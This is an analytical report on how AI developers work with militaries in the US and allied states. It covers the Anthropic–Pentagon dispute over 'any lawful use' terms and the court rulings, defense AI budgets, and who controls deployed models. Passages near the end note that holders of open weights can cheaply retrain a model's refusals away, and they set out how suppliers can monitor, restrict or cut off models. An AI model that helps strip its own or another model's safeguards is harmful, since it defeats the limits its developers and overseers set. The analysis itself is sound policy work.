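# How AI developers' ties to the military differ between the United States and its allies

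## The American pattern and the countries compared with it

Companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, sell them to armed forces as well as to businesses and consumers. The best-documented military customer is the United States. France, the United Kingdom, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Ukraine also bring AI companies into military work. Observers often say that these countries spend less than the United States, keep more state control over the software and sponsor their suppliers more openly, and that their engineers protest less and their publics hold different opinions.

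A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the best capability available. For the allied states, the term also covers the leading national developer, even though it usually trails the American firms. "Allied" is used somewhat loosely to include the UAE and Ukraine, which are close security partners of the United States but have no mutual defense treaty with it.

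AI developers work with militaries in several ways. Most often a developer sells access to a model, and analysts or clerks ask it questions much as a civilian customer would. It may also adapt the model by training it on military material or changing what it refuses to do, or send engineers to work alongside a unit and build tools around the model. Some companies supply weapons software, which steers a drone, sorts possible targets or, in the most extreme case, decides to fire. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit appeals court, described that extreme case for Claude as a system that selects a target by itself, judges that the criteria for engagement are met and launches the strike.

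These activities overlap. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that Claude was in use on classified networks inside Maven, a toolkit from the data company Palantir. So a developer that thinks of itself as selling access may find its model inside another company's military software.

The developer's control also depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can update it, watch for forbidden uses or switch it off. In an on-premises deployment, the model runs on computers the customer owns or controls, and the customer can air-gap them, cutting them off from the public internet and the supplier's network. Some developers publish open weights, a model's trained parameters, which anyone can download, run and modify within the licence. Governments that ask for "sovereign AI" want some mix of these arrangements,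 but they use the term loosely. It can mean the power to run a model, to change it, or to keep it running without another state's permission.

| Country | Leading developer | Buyer for the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral AI | Armed forces ministry, through AMIAD, its agency for defense AI |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind; Faculty | Ministry of Defence |
| Germany | Helsing | Bundeswehr |
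| Canada | Cohere | Department of National Defence |
| Japan | Sakana AI | Ministry of Defense |
| South Korea | Naver; LG AI Research | Ministry of National Defense |
| United Arab Emirates | G42; Technology Innovation Institute | UAE armed forces |
| Ukraine | Many small makers of drone software, no frontier developer | Ministry of Defence |

The rows are not directly comparable, and a pairing does not prove that there is a large contract. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. Helsing makes military software and drones but does not sell a general-purpose model. Many allied forces also buy American models, either directly or inside a contractor's software, so these developers are not necessarily their countries' only suppliers.

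### The agreements of July 2025 and "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with four American developers: Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, OpenAI, and xAI, which makes Grok. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. That is a ceiling on what the Pentagon could order, and nobody should read it as revenue. (The Trump administration now calls the Pentagon the Department of War, and the court papers use that name.)

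Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The military had used Claude in connection with operations since 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A government version, Claude Gov, followed in March 2025. In those months the Pentagon praised Anthropic, gave it a Top Secret facility clearance and awarded it the $200 million contract, according to Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*, a lawyer's commentary on the dispute. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons applied throughout.

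Usage limits are a developer's restrictions on what its model may be used for. The developer can impose them by contract, by training the model to refuse, or both. Anthropic used both methods. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and had trained it to follow a written "constitution" of principles.

The Pentagon instead wanted an "any lawful use" term, which lets the military use a model for every purpose the law permits, with no further limits set by the developer. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later court petition dated the demand to September 2025. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general, directing the department to put the term into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals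 opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The term lets the customer decide, since the customer's own lawyers are the first to say what the law allows. It sounds modest because no supplier would openly ask to protect unlawful use, but it also leaves a good deal open. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Federal agencies can also lawfully buy commercial data about Americans, including phone location records, which an AI model could combine at a scale no team of analysts could manage.

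Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. By its own account, it kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an account friendly to the Pentagon, reports that the company permitted weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The dispute was therefore over two exceptions to a broad permission for military use, and Anthropic had never refused to work with the armed forces.

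### The refusal and the designation

The dispute escalated when Anthropic raised concerns about the use of Claude in a sensitive overseas mission. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identified the mission as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. RedState wrote that defense officials then began to ask whether they could count on Claude in the middle of an operation.

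On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the "all lawful uses" term. Amodei refused on the 26th. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that around the same time Hegseth proposed forcing Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

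On the day of the deadline, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military decisions, and President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using the company's products within six months (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). Late that evening, OpenAI announced that it had agreed terms with the Pentagon. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which the National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* described as a secondary boycott.

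The formal steps followed within about a week. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk. That legal finding lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' defense work. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with the company, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

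It is hard to say how much this hurt Anthropic. The company told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Investors were less worried, and valued it at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. A smaller company with more of its sales in defense would have found it much harder to refuse.

### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's

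The Pentagon's practical worry is that if a developer trains a model to refuse some tasks, commanders can't be sure it won't refuse an important one at a bad moment. This worry had some basis. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from carrying out tasks for government users more than once, and that the argument over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as intended.

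The worry is constitutional as well as practical. In the American system, the president and the secretary of defense answer for the use of force, and a private company does not. Voters can remove a president who orders something lawful but repugnant, but not a company's board of directors. A developer with a say over military operations would also have that say under every later government, including ones whose aims the developer's current admirers might share.

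Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, added a commercial argument in a television interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduced. He argued that weapons developers make up much of the Pentagon's supply chain, so a tool they may not use for weapons development is a risk to that chain. This account of the dispute is doubtful, because Anthropic permitted weapons development by the time the talks failed, if the summary of the case above is right, and its petition describes only two remaining prohibitions. Michael may have been referring to older terms.

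Anthropic told Reuters, for *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. A model that identifies a false target may kill people whom no human chose to kill. The company also holds that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. Neither argument depends on distrust of a particular administration, though the argument against surveillance gets stronger the less one trusts the people in charge.

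The Pentagon's position also seems inconsistent. The limits were in place while it was praising Anthropic and giving it contracts. If they made Claude a danger to national security in March 2026, they presumably did so in July 2025 too. Hegseth's idea of compelling Anthropic to supply the military treats the company as essential, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding that it is a hazard.

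The reliability argument seems weaker than it first looks. All the major developers train their models to refuse some requests, and all large models fail in ways nobody predicts. The government conceded in the San Francisco case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from the other developers in refusing to sign the term. The Pentagon's argument about authority is stronger because it does not depend on Claude being unusually unreliable. However, it assumes that existing law sufficiently limits military AI, and Anthropic's two exceptions concern the very areas where that is most doubtful.

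### Eight suppliers for the classified networks

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI) and Reflection, a young company backed by NVIDIA. It added Oracle hours later. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not give a start date or prices.

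Michael explained that day that the department had found it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He described the group as a deliberate mix of proprietary model companies, infrastructure companies and, as a new effort, open-source providers. The inclusion of open-source providers complicates the view that open models are a speciality of US allies.

Because of the eight agreements, a refusal by any one company could achieve less. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September Michael had moved about 90% of the classified AI workload off Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. A presidential memo in June had gone further, requiring vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" and later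 regrets it can therefore no longer change such a model on its own.

The break was still incomplete. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cited CNBC. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, at the time of the May announcement. When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael said only that it did not use it for "war activities", the supply chain or the things Anthropic refuses.

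### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had issued two designations under two laws, and the laws send challenges to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which defines this as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that a vendor does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by in effect permanently debarring the company without the required notice and hearing. Each of these grounds was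 sufficient alone, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

The judge found that the technical case for the designation amounted to a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. In it, Michael assumed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after deployment, a claim the government later dropped. Her order struck down the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but it did not require the Pentagon to buy anything.

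The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second designation, which rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain security law. In April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one.

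The wording of Section 4713 explains much of the difference. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, and it does not mention an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" its ordinary meaning, which does not require a bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions were noble but thought them irrelevant. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* pointed out, it also did not matter that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery, because the restrictions are already inside it.

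Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. On a broader reading, the government could designate any contractor that openly enforces a term the government dislikes. Lawyers who advise contractors see the same difficulty. The National Law Review observed that, under the majority's reading, a software supplier could count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying its bill or if it sends out updates. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

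The statutes do not fully explain why the two courts disagreed. They also drew opposite conclusions about motive from much the same facts. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and pointed out that the department had kept negotiating through years of the company's advocacy. The courts differed partly because Lin was also judging the president's order and the boycott, which are much harder to explain as procurement, but they also simply disagreed about why the government acted. They differed on procedure too, with the D.C. Circuit majority treating the missing advance notice as harmless on the grounds that a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

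Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. No decision on the request or settlement had become public by early December 2026. On 3 December, White House officials met Anthropic and five other companies to discuss a voluntary accord on AI safety (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The White House was planning safety audits with Anthropic while another part of the government still listed the company as a security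 risk.

Constantin argues that a fight like this could not happen in Europe because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. On this view, a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, with no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. Constantin seems right about the Act, but the claim that there would be no designation to challenge goes too far, because the EU's 2009 directive on defense procurement already lets a ministry exclude a supplier it finds too unreliable for its security. No allied government appears to have used such a power against its own leading AI developer over usage limits. That may reflect a gentler relationship, or it may equally mean that no allied developer has yet refused anything its government badly wanted.

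### Five claims about the allies

The following claims describe the supposed differences between the American pattern and the allied one specifically enough that evidence could prove them wrong.

1. Allied governments pay AI developers less for military work than the Pentagon does, even relative to the size of their defense budgets. The Pentagon's requests for AI run to billions of dollars, so the first half is close to certain, and the claim stands or falls on the second.

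2. Allied forces mostly run models on computers they control, often with open weights, while American forces mostly use closed models that the supplier or a cloud company operates. France's agreement with Mistral is the usual example. The open-source providers among the Pentagon's eight suppliers count against the claim, and so would an allied ministry that relied mainly on American cloud services.

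3. Allied governments treat their leading developer as a national champion, a company they promote through purchases, funding, diplomacy or ownership, whereas the United States deals with its developers through ordinary contracts. The claim fails if Washington promotes its own companies in the same ways, or if the allied deals turn out to be plain procurement.

4. Employees of allied developers protest against military work less often than employees of American ones, and win less when they do. The American record includes a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in support of Anthropic, a competitor. A comparable campaign inside an allied company would weaken the claim, provided one allows for how much smaller these companies are.

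5. People in allied countries differ from Americans in how far they accept military AI, by more than they differ from one another. If polls that ask the same question find wider gaps between, say, Germany and South Korea than between either of them and the United States, there is no allied opinion to speak of.

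## How much militaries spend on AI and how far developers depend on it

Published budgets are a poor test of the first claim about the allies, which concerns payments to AI developers. Most of what the press calls AI spending never reaches a company that trains models. Much of it buys drones or counter-drone equipment, and another large part goes to data centers and their chips. Payments to developers such as OpenAI or Mistral are far smaller, and governments often don't publish them.

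A single total for "military AI" is not very useful, because a country can spend heavily on one of these and very little on the others. Ukraine, for example, buys many drones but has no frontier developer to pay, and a ministry could give all its clerks chatbots without buying any drones.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for what people often call "AI and autonomy" in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* describes the sum more narrowly, as money for autonomous systems, with a further $3.1 billion for defenses against drones. The $13.4 billion includes some AI software as well as the vehicles it steers.

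For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. That would be a 24,070% increase from the $225.9 million the group received the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending bills by a simple majority.

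Most of that $53.6 billion would not pay for AI in the ordinary sense. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $16.9 billion to buying unmanned vehicles, $14.4 billion to defenses against them, $13.5 billion to logistics (including thousands of containers) and $4.3 billion to personnel, exercises and upkeep. The part that looks most like AI is the $4.5 billion, about 8% of the total, for software and control systems that let drones work together. The department also describes the whole sum as a multi-year investment, so comparing it with another country's annual spending exaggerates the gap.

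For computing, the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" and $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". "Sovereign" here means that the American government owns the machines. The AI Arsenal would consist of government-owned data centers that are secure enough for classified work and full of graphics processors and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.

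Some of these figures overlap. A $46 billion request, which the department also calls Sovereign AI Infrastructure, consists of the $29.5 billion, the $4.2 billion, and $12.3 billion in operating money for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks. The $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance" initiative is the reconciliation part of the DAWG's $54.6 billion under another name.

The requests for the drone group and computing come to $100.6 billion with the overlaps removed. The department also asked for $2.4 billion for a largely classified program called AI-Enabled Deterrence and $500 million for a set of AI demonstration projects. That brings the total to $103.5 billion, about 7% of the department's entire $1.45 trillion request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) also lists $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems, including an uncrewed refueling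 aircraft. The $103.5 billion total excludes that sum because it may include the DAWG's $1 billion from the regular budget.

Little of this would go directly to the companies that make the models. The clearest public figure for what they could receive is still the combined $800 million ceiling of the four July 2025 agreements. Even if the Pentagon had ordered the full amount, it would have been less than 2% of the computing request.

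The models also have no budget line of their own. Military commands buy most of their AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, the same ones that pay for training and repairs, according to Lackey (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. The Iran war has drained those accounts. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money to relieve the strain, but the request included no dedicated sum for AI software. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and would benefit from dedicated funding, but his description of the accounts still explains why outsiders can't add up what the Pentagon pays for models.

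### What Congress has enacted

Congress has enacted very little of this. For fiscal 2026 it passed a regular defense bill of $839.2 billion, on top of more than $150 billion for defense from an earlier reconciliation law, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The DAWG's $225.9 million is the clearest enacted figure for the programs above. The $4.2 billion computing line had no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. It is less clear how much of the $13.4 billion for autonomous systems Congress enacted.

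Fiscal 2027 spending was still not final in early December 2026. A stopgap law held spending largely at the previous year's level until 11 December (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). The White House was preparing for another stopgap until 31 March and asked Congress to make exceptions for programs that could not wait. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists munitions, submarines, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile shield among these programs, but not drones or AI computing.

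The reconciliation bill had worse prospects. Republicans had not passed it in the months when they could have, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, take control in January. President Trump insisted that the total "cannot be cut!", but according to the headline of Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*, reconciliation appeared to have hit a dead end. If the bill fails, Congress will have to rewrite much of the regular budget to fit in whatever it still wants, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

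Republicans on the spending committees disliked the plan too. The House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated" and gave the DAWG $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate committee's Republican majority proposed an additional $3 billion for the group in the regular budget in its summary, *Defense, 2027*. They objected to one-time money partly for practical reasons. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that stopgap laws don't extend reconciliation funding, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

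Funding for the data centers looks more vulnerable than funding for the drones. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists Golden Dome, autonomous systems and munitions, but not AI infrastructure, among the priorities the Senate draft would fund through annual appropriations. On present evidence, the DAWG can expect a few billion dollars for 2027, which is many times what it had before but far less than $54.6 billion.

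### What the allies plan to spend

France has the clearest figure among U.S. allies. Its military programming law, which plans defense spending from 2024 to 2030, originally set aside €2 billion for AI, or a little under €300 million a year. That was about 0.5% of the roughly €413 billion planned in all. France revised the law in 2026, and the AI sum may have grown. Parliament still votes on the money each year. The sum covers AI in general, so only part of it can go to Mistral. The law set aside a separate €5 billion for drones over the same period, about 1.2% of the total.

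The best figure for the United Kingdom's military AI spending is for drones. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current Parliament. Spread over five years, that is about £800 million a year, or 1.3% of a defense budget of a little over £60 billion. The government also promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to link sensors with weapons. This program is closer to what a frontier developer might supply, but the money also covers networks and other equipment, and the share for AI is unclear.

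Japan's cabinet approved about ¥100 billion in fiscal 2026 for SHIELD, a system of coastal defense drones. That is about 1.1% of a defense budget of about ¥9 trillion. The full share for drones is higher because this figure excludes Japan's other unmanned systems.

Germany, Canada and South Korea do not appear to publish a comparable annual total for military AI. The missing German figure matters most because Germany's defense budget, about €108 billion in 2026, is the largest of any European ally's. Germany has ordered attack drones from Helsing and others, but a few contracts that may run for years don't show how much it spends on military AI annually. No government in the group seems to publish what its armed forces pay the national model developer either.

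The table converts allied sums at about $1.15 to the euro, $1.33 to the pound and 156 yen to the dollar, and gives multi-year plans as yearly averages.

| Spending | Amount per year | Share of defense budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Drones and autonomy** | | |
| United States, request for fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | 1.4% |
| United States, DAWG only, request for fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | 3.8% |
| United States, DAWG only, enacted for fiscal 2026 | $0.23 billion | 0.02% |
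| France, plan for 2024–2030 | $0.8 billion | 1.2% |
| United Kingdom, plan for this Parliament | $1.1 billion | 1.3% |
| Japan, SHIELD only, fiscal 2026 | $0.6 billion | 1.1% |
| **AI and computing** | | |
| United States, "artificial intelligence", request for fiscal 2025 | $1.8 billion | 0.2% |
| United States, computing infrastructure, request for fiscal 2027 | $46.0 billion | 3.2% |
| France, AI, plan for 2024–2030 | $0.3 billion | 0.5% |

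### How the gap changes

The Pentagon's request for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 was about 12 times the British annual figure, 16 times the French and 21 times the Japanese. As a share of the defense budget, however, it was 1.4%, barely above the allied shares. The American share is based on the $961.6 billion total in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025). The governments define these categories differently, so a difference of two or three tenths of a percentage point is not meaningful.

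The 2027 request would also create a gap in shares, of about three to one for drones. But that gap depends on a reconciliation bill that has probably failed, and on counting a multi-year sum as one year's spending.

For AI apart from drones, whether the United States or France devotes more of its defense budget depends on the year. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion under the heading of artificial intelligence for fiscal 2025. That was more than five times France's annual plan, but as a share of the defense budget it was less than half the French level. The heading probably missed AI inside other programs, so the true American share was higher. If Congress paid for the $46 billion of computing, the American share would be more than six times the French one, with France's plan unchanged.

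However, the claim is about payments to developers, and there is little evidence on those. Even if the Pentagon had spent all $800 million of the four ceilings in one year, that would have been about 0.08% of its request for fiscal 2026. France would match that share if it paid model developers about a sixth of its annual AI money, or roughly €50 million. It could conceivably spend that much, but it isn't clear that it does. The allies certainly pay less in total, but nobody has shown that they pay less relative to their budgets.

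### The Pentagon's view of its allies

American officials tend to talk about the absolute gap in resources. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that NATO members and the Five Eyes partners (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) "don't have the resources that we do". He said they also lacked America's experience and scale, and that his office was helping them avoid some of the Pentagon's mistakes. The quotation comes from The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace*, which took it from other press reports.

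European governments and defense companies argue that dependence on American systems is itself a strategic weakness, according to The Next Web, which quotes no European official. If allies learn military AI from the United States, they are likely to end up with the same suppliers and technical choices. Some European startups add that a smaller budget can be an advantage, because a ministry that isn't committed to a multiyear program can replace a system quickly. The article's main example is Ukraine, which adapts cheap autonomous weapons every few weeks with a fraction of the money.

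Stanley is right about the totals. The Next Web goes a little further, claiming that no European ministry has an AI budget on the scale of the Pentagon's $800 million in agreements. This is true of the French AI plan, but Britain plans to spend more than $800 million a year on autonomous systems, so the claim depends on whether drones count as AI spending.

The Ukrainian example is good evidence about drones. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who presented the Pentagon's 2027 request, told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight with drones cheaply and at scale. The example is much weaker evidence about large models, because training one takes a great deal of computing power, and quick adaptation at the front is no substitute for that. The €450 million that Helsing has raised, which the article also mentions, doesn't refute Stanley's point either,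 since it came from investors and not from a defense budget.

### How much the developers need the money

The Pentagon has far more money than any allied defense ministry, but its leading developers depend on it less. Defense made up 10–15% of Mistral's revenue in May 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue that month was $47 billion, and the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement was about 0.4% of that. To match Mistral's share, Anthropic would have needed $4.7 billion to $7 billion a year in defense sales, or roughly 24 to 35 times the ceiling.

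The two percentages measure different things. Mistral's is a share of actual revenue, and it may cover defense companies and foreign ministries as well as the French armed forces. Anthropic's is the most the Pentagon could have ordered under one agreement, as a share of the company's total projected revenue. That agreement ran for two years, so the maximum comes to about 0.2% of revenue a year if spread evenly.

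The contract's size relative to Anthropic's revenue also depends on the date. In August 2025, a month after signing, Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of just over $5 billion, and the contract's ceiling was about 4% of that. The company had grown a good deal by the time the dispute peaked in February 2026. If the Pentagon had demanded "any lawful use" as a condition of signing in 2025, refusing would have looked more expensive than it did in 2026.

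The calculation also leaves out the largest risk, which was losing customers other than the Pentagon. Anthropic sold to civilian agencies and defense contractors too, which helps explain why it warned the court of losses in the billions. A $2 billion loss would have been about 4% of the May run rate, ten times the share suggested by the ceiling alone. That would have hurt, but a company growing so fast could have survived it.

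So Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms. But its low dependence on military sales doesn't explain why it refused, because Google needed the money even less and is one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks. A developer that hardly depends on military sales can follow its own judgment, and some developers judge that they should accept the terms.

A break with the defense ministry would hurt Mistral more. A company that lost 10–15% of its revenue would probably have to cut its plans or find new investors, and the break might worry its other public customers. This is an inference from the numbers, and there is no French case to check it against. A ministry in that position might never need to threaten its supplier, because the company could work out for itself what it would lose.

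But bargaining power also depends on how easily the customer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon had several other American developers to choose from, while France has no second national developer of Mistral's standing. If France wants a French model, it needs Mistral, perhaps as much as Mistral needs the contract. The ministry could buy an American model, but it would give up some of the independence it was paying for. Mistral may therefore have more room to insist on terms than one would expect from its revenue, as long as the French government still cares where its models come from.

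Beyond the frontier developers, nationality is also a poor guide to how much a company depends on the military. Lackey notes that most American defense technology startups need government contracts to repay their investors, even though the whole sector receives less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract money. Such a company could hardly refuse a term the Pentagon insisted on. Germany's Helsing is in much the same position because it has no large civilian business. Anthropic could refuse such a term because it had millions of other customers, and no allied developer has yet built a civilian business of that size.

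## On-premises deployment and open weights

A government can call an AI system sovereign because the computers are on one of its own bases, even if an American company trained the model, employs the operators and supplies the updates. Testing the claim that allied forces mostly run AI on machines they control therefore requires first defining control.

France's armed forces ministry is more specific than most about digital sovereignty. Its *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* ties the ministry's sovereignty to data storage, control of the models and ownership of computing capacity. A supplier can still interfere in some ways that this list omits.

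### Six kinds of control

The location of the computers is the easiest thing to check. No foreign court can seize computers on a French base, but a foreign company may still operate them. The operator matters more for secrecy, because whoever runs a system can usually see what passes through it. The operator can also shut the system down.

The laws a supplier must obey can matter even when the supplier is friendly. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. In May 2026 Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, told a French parliamentary inquiry that a cloud service isn't sovereign merely because its owner has a local subsidiary. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), she also wanted assurance that no foreign entity controls the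 company and that American courts can't reach the data.

Disconnecting a system from the internet limits what US authorities can obtain under the CLOUD Act, because the provider can't hand over data it can't access. It doesn't protect against export controls, which the US government could use to stop an American company from delivering the next version.

The other kinds of control concern who holds the model's weights, who may modify them and who can cut off updates. Weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can keep running the model. Permission to modify them matters because trained refusals, like Claude's, stay in the model after delivery, but a customer that holds the weights and may retrain them can remove most of these refusals fairly cheaply. A model still works without updates, but it falls behind newer ones, and known security holes gradually accumulate in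 the software around it.

No country controls all of this. General Dominique Luzeaux, who advises one of NATO's two strategic commands on digital technology, told the same inquiry that he preferred to talk about choosing one's dependencies, with "reversibility" as the goal (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 7*, 2026). For a defense ministry, that would mean being able to leave a supplier before the supplier's decisions do serious damage.

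### What a supplier can see, restrict or withdraw

Most military deployments resemble one of four arrangements. The table gives the usual terms, and a contract can change nearly all of them.

| | Developer's cloud | Air-gapped cloud run by a foreign firm | Licensed proprietary weights on the customer's machines | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the computers stand | Data center of the developer or a cloud company | Customer's country, often a military site | Customer's site | Customer's choice |
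| Who operates them | Developer or cloud company | Foreign firm's cleared staff | Customer, often with the supplier's help | Customer, or a contractor it picks |
| Whose law binds the supplier | Its home state's, and that of the state with the servers | Mainly its home state's | Its home state's | The publisher's home state's, with little effect on existing copies |
| Who holds the weights | Developer | Foreign firm, inside the sealed system | Customer has a copy that the supplier owns | Anyone who downloads them |
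| Who may modify the model | Developer | Foreign firm; customer only with the tools it provides | Customer, as far as the contract allows | Anyone, within the licence |
| Who can cut off updates | Developer or its government | Foreign firm or its government | Supplier or its government | Publisher, for its own new versions |
| **What the supplier can see** | Questions and answers, unless the contract or design prevents it | What its staff see on site | Nothing, unless the customer sends it | Nothing |
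| **What it can restrict** | Any use, at any time, through filters and account rules | Uses that the model refuses or the contract forbids | The same, with no staff on site to notice a breach | Uses that the licence forbids; customer can train refusals away |
| **What it can withdraw** | The whole service, at once | Staff, repairs and updates | The licence, support and updates | Future versions only |

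A developer that objects to an operation can block the customer's account within minutes if the model runs in the developer's cloud. With an air-gapped system, the developer may have to wait to act until the customer needs a repair or an update. That could be months away, long enough to fight a campaign. A ministry that planned to use the system for ten years would still need the supplier's cooperation, however.

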